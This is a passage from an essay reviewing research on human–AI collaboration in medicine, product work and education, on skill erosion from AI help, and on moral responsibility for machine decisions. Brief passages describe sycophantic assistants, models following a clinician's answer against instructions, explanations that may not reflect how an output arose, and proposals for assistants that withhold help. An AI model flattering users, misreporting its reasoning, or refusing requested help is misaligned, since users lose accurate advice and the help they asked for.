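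Shi and colleagues then tried automatic rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and pairings, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better side alone, because confidence was too weak a guide to which answer was right. In a pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

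People were less useful as a check when they got AI help before answering. Without help, they correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the questions Sonnet got wrong. That fell to 20.6 per cent when Sonnet offered them three possible answers. It fell by almost as much when Google's Gemini split the question into parts and left the uncertain ones to the person. On one set of questions, though, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts. The researchers did not assign people to these conditions at random, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

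### Doctors with a language model

Two trials come closest to the doctor's situation. Both gave doctors the same written cases and scored them the same way. In one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour in late 2023. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

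"Alone" is slightly misleading here, because a physician had already examined each patient, decided what to record and ordered the tests. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave the model, while the physicians received no training in using it, so some of the gap may reflect how they used it, as Goh and colleagues suggest.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4 that some of the same researchers then built to behave more like a colleague. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case. The system then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first.

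Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent without it. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, too close to the two assisted scores to establish a difference. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement on the earlier trial to the collaborative design. The design may be the reason, but they had no group using ordinary GPT-4, and more of their clinicians had used such systems before. The 75 per cent also came from the first answers of clinicians who later revised them with the AI's help, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the answers again. Among those clinicians, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

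The AI-first group scored about nine points higher on that part, which matters most to a patient. This counts against the advice that doctors should commit to a view before seeing the AI's. One reason may be that the AI copied the clinicians' diagnoses when they went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, but 3 per cent when the AI did, even though it was instructed to disregard the clinician's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which covers eight models, describes this influence as sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful.

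A hospital could avoid the problem by having the doctor and the machine each record an opinion before seeing the other's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) includes this among the things designers of a joint system must settle, along with who has information the other lacks and when an experiment should decide between them. In the emergency department, that experiment might be a second blood test.

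In a review of the wider medical evidence, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The clinicians' notes improved, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26 to 36 per cent. Pairing a person with an AI can still be worthwhile if it saves time. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people doing it by hand, in much less time.

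### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Creation tasks looked more promising in the 2024 analysis, and the best-known field experiment on such a task took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 of the company's professionals work on real product problems. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research and development specialist, and either way with or without a system based on GPT-4.

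Individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Commercial staff working without AI tended to propose commercial solutions and researchers technical ones, but both groups made more balanced proposals when they used it. AI seems to have supplied part of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed.

This doesn't establish that the AI worked as a partner, because a machine can broaden someone's ideas without asking questions or raising objections. A machine that only answered questions might have done as well if it knew about both packaging chemistry and supermarket shelves. All four groups also included people, so the experiment demonstrates augmentation but can't show whether the staff improved on what the AI would have proposed by itself.

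### What a person adds when the machine is better

If machines keep improving, checking their answers will become harder and bring less benefit. The table shows this for a doctor who answers 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, again assuming independent errors.

| AI alone is right (%) | Disagreements in 100 cases | Share she must judge correctly to beat the AI (%) | Most the pair can gain over the AI (points) |
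|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 37.5 | 50 | 18.8 |
| 85 | 32.5 | 65 | 11.3 |
| 95 | 27.5 | 86 | 3.8 |
| 99 | 25.5 | 97 | 0.8 |

A doctor working with a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time might disagree with it about one patient in four, and she would nearly always be the one who was wrong. If she tends to get the same cases wrong as the machine, she has even less chance of improving on its results.

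In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), the physician Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue that AI alone will probably soon outperform both doctors and doctors using AI at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect doctors who step in to correct the AI to make its results worse. Their evidence includes the 2024 meta-analysis and GPT-4's 92 per cent in Goh's trial. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, adds that the four make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and that two of them have commercial interests in autonomous care.

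Their argument is strong against letting a weaker judge overrule a stronger one on every case, but much weaker against hybrids in general. In Everett's trial, doctors with AI did about as well as the AI, and in the chest-pain example the doctor improved the result despite being worse than the AI overall. The researchers also tested old models, so their results probably understate what AI can do alone, but nobody knows whether newer models would widen the gap with assisted doctors or improve those doctors' performance too.

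In his reply to the article, the physician Sumant Ranji points out that many of the studies scored separate steps of care, often on simulated patients, and that doing better on these steps need not make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. His warning is fair, but it applies equally to the case for doctors working with AI, which is what the trial tested.

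A person can still add information. Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to cognitive tasks, and somebody has to press on the man's calf before any system can use the result. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a similar answer from the head of the American Medical Association, who said that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

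A person may also prevent rare but serious errors that barely affect average accuracy. A doctor who catches one clot the machine missed but orders several needless scans makes the pair less accurate than the machine alone. An experimenter would count this as a failure of synergy, but she may still have done more good than harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this reason for keeping people involved, provided that people do catch such errors, which few experiments are large enough to check.

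On long tasks, a person can do more than accept or reject an answer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) reports from the same announcement that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on limited pieces of it. In Engelbart's terms, the person keeps the executive capability.

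The figure can support either side. Defenders of human involvement can say that even a leading developer, using its own agents on its own kind of work, usually has to step in before a long task succeeds. Sceptics can reply that up to half of those tasks succeeded without intervention, and that this share will probably grow. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent needed one, since a researcher may answer a trivial question or redirect work that would have turned out well anyway. OpenAI could test whether interventions help by letting agents do a random selection of these tasks without them and comparing the results.

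## What AI help does to people's ability to work without it

A researcher can correct an AI agent that has gone wrong only if she knows how to do the work herself. In all three models, the user needs similar knowledge to direct the machine, judge its advice or understand its objections. If relying on the machine makes her worse at a step of the work, she also becomes worse at all of these.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can weaken the skills operators need to run a plant themselves. Designers automate what they can and usually leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. The operator therefore takes over when she is out of practice and the work is unusually hard.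 According to Bainbridge, the operators of her day had learned by running their plants manually, and automated plants relied on that experience, which later operators would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem,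 and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

The second experiment repeated this with 11 assisted problems and a short test beforehand. The third used reading comprehension questions, five with help and three without. The whole session took about 15 minutes. The table shows the percentages of the final, unassisted problems that people solved and skipped.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI at any point |
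|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57 | 73 | 20 | 11 |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| 3: reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost its weakest members, while the AI group kept nearly all of its own. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage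 points to 6.

People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Much of the gap may be missed practice, since the control group had just worked through a dozen problems that many of the others had handed to GPT-5. Missed practice doesn't explain the skipping as well, because wrong guesses weren't penalized. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. They add that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant and, with no money at stake, stopped trying. The control groups in the last two experiments also lost a sidebar, but it had held only old solutions or general test tips, which few people would miss.

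After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61 per cent who said they had mainly sought answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. The 27 per cent who said they had sought hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as the control group. The other 12 per cent, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89 per cent.

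Participants chose whether to seek answers or hints, so these differences do not show that asking for hints protects people. Those who ignored the assistant had no more help than the control group but scored 12 points higher, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. Likewise, the answer-seekers may have been people who would have done worse anyway. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it measured skill only roughly. Still, the answer-seekers' scores fell 10 points from the pretest to the final problems, while the control group's barely changed. The overall loss of 6 points is firmer evidence, because participants were assigned to the AI group at random.

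### Hints instead of answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned students to different kinds of help in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups. One used "GPT Base", an ordinary chat interface with GPT-4. Another used "GPT Tutor", which incorporated material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All three groups later took an exam without help.

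Students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, then 17 per cent lower on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher during practice and, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about the same as the control group on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have judged both chatbots successful. These results clearly illustrate Salomon and colleagues' distinction between effects with a technology and effects of it.

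Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor largely prevented this harm, but its students did not do detectably better on the exam than students with textbooks. The two chatbots differed in both their use of hints and their material from teachers, so the experiment can't show which of these explains the different results.

Other tutoring research has found gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, found that those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received no help. The help included worked solutions, so seeing an answer doesn't necessarily stop people from learning. They may learn a good deal if they study the steps, but someone who only asks for the answer has little reason to do that.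 The experiment compared AI help with no help, though, whereas Bastani's control group had its usual resources.

Companies now offer settings meant to build users' understanding. Anthropic cites ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning and Explanatory modes in its own programming assistant, Claude Code, as examples. Bastani's team assigned each student a chatbot, but a student at home can switch to the ordinary one at any time. She will be most tempted to switch when she is stuck, which may be when practice would help her most.

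Liu and colleagues think that such measures might help a little but would be "band-aids". They want developers to optimise assistants for people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. Their example is a mentor who sometimes declines to help because the student needs to learn. This gives the partner model a duty that its advocates have not always stressed. The duty is hard to carry out, because a machine that withholds an answer has to judge that the user's future skill matters more than her present request. A student might accept this, but the doctor with eleven other patients almost certainly wouldn't, and her patients would also have reason to object.

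### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Defenders of AI assistance can reply that people need only enough skill to check the work, which may be less than they would need to do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None had used it before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It covered the skills people need to check a machine's work (understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors) but not writing code.

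Programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. If so, people cannot leave the work to AI and only check it, at least while a subject is new to them, because they learn to check the work by doing it.

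Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in different ways:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score (%) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39 | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35 | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 24 | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86 | 24 |
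| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65 | 22 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without AI. As in Liu's second experiment, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling already. The highest score comes from only two people. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea that the right kind of use preserves learning, but it says this part of the study does not establish cause.

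The pilot studies also suggest that people find it hard to resist using AI. In the first, 35 per cent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### Evidence from ordinary work and study

Bainbridge worried about experienced people losing skills they already had, and the most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas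 in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one extra patient in every 17 after the AI was introduced.

But nobody assigned procedures to the two periods at random, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Once the centres had AI, doctors may also have reserved it for certain patients, which would change who had the procedure without it. The review found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unassisted performance after they had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2026 Norwegian trial, likewise describes the evidence on improvement or deskilling over time as scarce.

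Trainees may even benefit from AI help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI detector later scored better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without one. This is weak evidence because the comparison involved only six endoscopists and looked back at existing records. Still, the box the detector draws around a growth could plausibly teach a beginner where to look, while an expert who expects the box may search less carefully.

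The largest body of data on students comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), a study by McGraw Hill and the University of California, Irvine, analysed 3.2 million learning sessions over ten years. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that students solve by manipulating a graph on the screen. A change in the students or the platform should affect both kinds, whereas chatbots should mainly affect the word problems.

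Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In separate placement tests, college students answered word problems faster than before only when nobody supervised them, which is hard to explain unless many of them were using AI.

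Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests to measure what students knew. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, while in unsupervised tests they rose by 85 per cent. A 25 per cent fall in odds is a smaller percentage fall in probability. For example, a student with a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cutting those odds by a quarter gives 1.125, or a 53 per cent chance. Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* reported that students were "25% less likely" to answer correctly, which would mean a fall from 60 to 45 per cent.

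Rismanchian and colleagues interpret the pattern as cognitive surrender on a large scale. But they could not see who used AI, and the students in the learning sessions were not the ones who took the placement tests. The data therefore don't show that any given student used a chatbot and then learned less. The estimated fall in the odds is also imprecise, ranging from 2 to 44 per cent. Still, the contrast between supervised and unsupervised answers makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation.

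The evidence about office workers is much weaker. Al-Sibai (2025), in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI*, reports on a survey in which Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked 319 people for examples of using AI at work and received more than 900. People who trusted the AI more said they did less critical thinking. This is a correlation between self-reports, and people may have trusted the AI most with routine jobs that needed little thought. Lee and colleagues repeat Bainbridge's warning about lost practice, but their survey cannot confirm it because it did not test anyone's ability to think.

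### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have always let some skills go, often sensibly. Few doctors need to calculate a risk score by hand, and it isn't worth spending years practising long division in case calculators fail. Programmers appear to be letting some skills go while improving others. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that with AI they read less documentation and learned fewer programming languages, or learned them more superficially, but were getting better at designing whole systems and directing AI agents.

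*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri and Houck, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, which sells AI programming tools. Many described doing familiar work faster, but 37 per cent described doing work that had previously been beyond them, and developers said they had learned new skills. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), however, most junior programmers said they learned faster with AI but less deeply, because they no longer had to work to find an answer. These studies rely on what people said about themselves, and people are poor judges of how much they have learned.

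A calculation supports letting some skills decline. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 per cent of cases correctly alone and 90 per cent with an AI system, but after years of using it she gets only 70 per cent right alone. If the system is available for a share *u* of her cases, her average accuracy is 90*u* + 70(1 − *u*) per cent, which is above 80 whenever *u* is more than one half. If the system is available 99 per cent of the time, her average is 89.8 per cent, so her patients are much better off than before she used it.

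The calculation covers only failures she can see, such as a network going down. When the system is running but wrong, she has to notice the mistake, and her declining skill makes that less likely. The 90 per cent therefore depends partly on the skill she is losing. A skill is safer to give up if failures are obvious without it. A driver can see that a sat-nav has frozen, but a recommendation to discharge a man with a clot looks the same as a good one.

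It also matters what else depends on the skill. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do the fractions. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* raises a similar doubt about engineers, who reported breaking problems into parts less often. Nobody knows yet whether people need that skill to direct AI well. If they do, engineers are losing practice at part of the job they are expected to move into.

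### Longer use

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, so their study has the same limitation. With experience, people may also learn what to hand over to AI and what to practise themselves. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference in results between shorter and longer periods of AI use. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what students can still do long after they stop using AI.

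The longest records come from observational studies. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025, and inferred likely AI use from their practice records. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill, but this was not the case among those who had qualified for two international contests, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. Among newer programmers who reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted further towards AI tended to perform better when working without it. The study suggests that some people use AI to support their practice and others to replace it, and that contests that forbid AI mostly admit the first group. However, the data cannot rule out the possibility that strong programmers improve however they practise.

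*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to find. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage records cover far more people, but they mostly show how people apply skills they already have. The paper claims that these sources would be poor at detecting whether AI erodes learning at scale, but does not claim that such erosion has been proven.

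It will take even longer to get evidence about the later operators Bainbridge described, who never learned to do the work manually. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so an American student who started medical school that autumn qualified only this year. The doctors in Goh's and Everett's trials had mostly learned to diagnose without ChatGPT. If their ability to question a machine comes from that experience, the trials may overstate how well the next generation of doctors will supervise the same systems.

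## Whether a machine can bear part of the moral responsibility

Suppose the man with chest pain goes home on the system's recommendation and dies two days later of a clot in the lung. His family will ask the doctor to explain herself, even if she has lost the skill to check the system's advice. The system read the record, weighed the findings and proposed the decision. It had task responsibility for much of the thinking, so it can seem unfair that she alone has to answer for the death. Few philosophers think that today's machines could take a full share of the moral responsibility. They disagree much more about whether that responsibility then falls on people or on nobody.

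### The responsibility gap

The makers and operators of an ordinary machine are held responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this practice breaks down with machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do and so cannot justly be held responsible for it. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

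In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon kills people who have surrendered, one might blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine, and Sparrow thought that none of them would fairly bear the blame. He also held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for deaths like these, and concluded that armies should not use the weapons. With its steps numbered, the argument runs:

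1. When a learning system causes a serious harm, somebody ought to be responsible for it.
2. People are responsible for a harm only if they could control what caused it and could foresee it.
3. Nobody who builds or uses a learning system can control or foresee what it will do.
4. The system itself cannot be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm, although somebody ought to be.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The word "foresee" is a good place to start, because it can mean two things. Premise 3 is most plausible if "foresee" means predicting a particular output, and premise 2 if it means knowing that a certain kind of harm might happen. The doctor could not have predicted that the system would misjudge this man, but she knew that such systems sometimes misjudge patients.

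*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues against the control requirement in premise 2. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but she is responsible for the injury because she knew the risk, weighed it against her wish to drive and chose to set out. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. It still allows for a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred.

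The chapter also gives reasons to doubt that a gap would matter as much as premise 1 suggests. People hold one another responsible partly to keep a harm from happening again, which an engineer may be able to do by repairing the system. They also do it to affirm the victim's worth, as a funeral does. But a family who wants to know why the hospital sent the man home will hardly be satisfied with a funeral.

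Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argued that "the responsibility gap" covers at least four problems. There may be nobody who is culpable, nobody who can explain the decision to the people it affected, nobody who accounts for it to the public, or nobody who takes on the duty of preventing harm. If a doctor used the system as an answer machine, for example, the family has someone to blame but no explanation.

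### Collaborators or instruments

Premise 3 treats the machine as acting on its own. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, rejected this view of automated cars and military robots. He granted that these machines are agents of a sort, since they pursue goals, represent their surroundings and follow rules. But people initiate, supervise and manage the machines' actions, and can stop them or take over. He therefore described the work as a collaboration in which the humans are responsible. He compared it to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would give new orders if necessary.

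For cases that involve several people, Nyholm suggested asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands roughly how it works. In the emergency department, these questions have different answers. The doctor can overrule the recommendation. The hospital may have set the level of risk above which the system advises against discharge, and the company understands the model. Only the hospital and the company see enough cases to notice that the system fails when nurses draw blood too early. In Nyholm's view, the responsibility stays with people, but the doctor doesn't bear all of it.

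Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agreed that the humans are responsible but denied that they and the machine collaborate. Two people who happen to walk down the same street are not taking a walk together, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two cases. On Margaret Gilbert's account, people who act together take on obligations to one another, which a machine cannot do unless it is already a moral agent. John Searle treated the intention to act together as a biological phenomenon, which excludes machines. Michael Bratman's account gives machines the best chance of counting as collaborators.

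In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Bratman required participants to intend the activity together, fit their plans to each other's, support one another, and have common knowledge of all this. Köhler used a later version of the account, which does not list support as a separate condition.

**Intending the activity together.** Each participant must intend that they do the activity together. A machine may be able to intend things in a thin sense. Köhler used a test from Christian List and Philip Pettit, which requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that specify how they should be, and the ability to act when the two differ. He thought that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, probably passes. But a self-driving car can intend to reach an address while its passenger intends to use the car to get home. Neither intends that they drive there together, and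 the car still does its job perfectly. An assistant that only answers the doctor's questions is much like the car. If it asks, unprompted, when the pain began, it behaves more as if it wanted the two of them to reach a safe decision, though it would behave the same way if it aimed only to give complete answers.

**Fitting plans together.** If the doctor plans to discharge the man at two o'clock and the machine plans a second troponin test at three, one of them has to change plans. Current assistants change theirs readily, nearly always to suit the user. This needn't disqualify them under the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account, which covers groups where subordinates adopt a boss's orders as part of their own plans. Köhler replied that the subordinates must still intend the joint activity, so a chain of command does not help a machine that lacks this intention.

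**Supporting one another.** Bratman imagined two singers performing a duet, each of whom would do nothing to help if the other faltered. They sing together intentionally, but they don't fully cooperate. Developers train assistants to be helpful, so they seem to do well at supporting a partner. But an assistant can support what the doctor wants at the moment instead of what the two of them set out to do. If she is tired and wants to hear that the man can go home, a sycophantic assistant will tell her he can.

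**Common knowledge.** Each participant must know that the other has these intentions, and know that the other knows this. The doctor cannot be sure that the machine has read the nurse's notes, let alone that it intends anything. She can ask, but it could produce a reassuring reply either way. A hospital could solve part of this problem by displaying which documents the system has read.

A current assistant can therefore do much of what Bratman's conditions describe, but it is doubtful whether it intends a joint activity, and the doctor cannot know that it does. Even meeting every condition would not make an assistant responsible, since the child in the bank robbery may well meet them all without being responsible.

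Köhler thought that the humans are responsible because of a more familiar relationship, their use of the machine as an instrument. An instrument can be an agent, as when people use horses to travel or police dogs to find drugs. People already have rules about who is at fault when an animal hurts someone. A breeder must train the dog properly, make sure that a handler can control it and warn buyers about the risks. The handler must know those risks and keep the dog away from bystanders. In Köhler's view, developers and users of AI have similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over the instrument.

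Köhler rejected the claim that unpredictability removes these duties. If nobody can tell whether an armed robot will do something terrible, sending it into battle is reckless. If a system is reliable but occasionally fails, its users knowingly run a risk, as they do with a well-trained dog. Sometimes the risk is small and everyone takes proper care, but somebody still gets hurt. Köhler called this an accident for which nobody is responsible, so in such cases he denied premise 1 as well as premise 3.

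The dispute between Nyholm and Köhler makes little difference to which people are responsible, but it affects what the doctor may expect of the machine. She might reasonably expect it to alert her when something is going wrong if it is her collaborator. But an instrument has no obligations to her, so if the machine is one, she needs to ask the hospital and the manufacturer what warnings they built in.

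### What a full partner would need

In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) accept that machines can be partners in a weak sense. They classify interactions by whether the human and machine share a goal, and whether people anticipated everything the machine might do. The medical examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of interaction | Shared goal | What people anticipated | Example |
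|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | All or part of the machine's task | A virus scanner that pauses when the doctor needs the computer's memory |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by people | Everything the machine might do | A program that adds up a risk score |
| Cooperation | Yes, set by people | Only part of what it might do | A learning system that finds a new warning sign in old records |
| Social partnership | Can take any of the forms above | Depends on what the partners are, not on this | Two doctors treating the same man |

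Language models belong in the row for cooperation. To show how much a machine can contribute there, Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. It takes a winding route through the shade, which looks foolish, and the scientists on Earth nearly override it. Months later, they discover that unknown energy fields in the sunlit areas would have drained its batteries. The rover helped find something that nobody had programmed it to look for, but only the scientists understood the discovery.

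Others must be able to treat a social partner as an end in itself, not merely as a means. Schmidt and Loidolt think that this requires conscious experience, and that partners must also be able to perceive each other as conscious and have a genuine interest of their own in the shared goal. A user cannot create such a partnership by treating a machine as a partner, however sincerely.

This standard may be too strict. Schmidt and Loidolt say that people can partner with children and even with working animals, which is in tension with their later claim that strict partnership requires human-like agents. The requirement that a partner have an interest in the goal is easier to defend. If the man dies, the doctor may lose her licence and will probably lose sleep, while the system loses nothing. The company that sells the system may lose a lot, but that doesn't give the system itself an interest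 in the goal.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the related point that blame has no purpose unless it can affect whoever receives it. The chapter leaves open whether a machine could feel anything. It uses a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that do the same work, which raises the question of whether it would still be absurd to suppose that a machine might feel pain. The chapter adds that feeling pain is not enough for responsibility, since nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase.

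In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object that machines have no part in setting the goal. A machine may have great freedom in how it pursues the goal, but a human always chooses it, and that human may not be the user. An employer who provides an AI "co-worker" owns it and can have it serve the employer's interests. Evans, Robbins and Bryson warn that the word "collaboration" hides this control, extending Bryson's earlier argument that makers and owners should keep the blame. For example, if the hospital had set up the system to keep beds free, a doctor who thought of it as a colleague might not realise that it favoured discharging patients.

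Human employees also work towards goals that other people set. A junior doctor doesn't choose her hospital's targets, but she can question a target, refuse to follow it or resign, and if she follows it, an inquiry can ask her why. Developers can train a machine to object or refuse too, as Anthropic does with Claude, although they choose what it will object to.

A person who answers for a decision must have reasons of her own. A language model can give reasons for discharging the man as fluently as any doctor, but in Jones and colleagues' experiments, models produced arguments for whichever answer the researchers assigned to them. Barristers also argue for whoever pays them, but one can ask a barrister what she really believes, and she may suffer for it if she lies. A model has nothing to lose by being wrong, and if someone asks it the same question, its reply may not describe what produced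 its recommendation.

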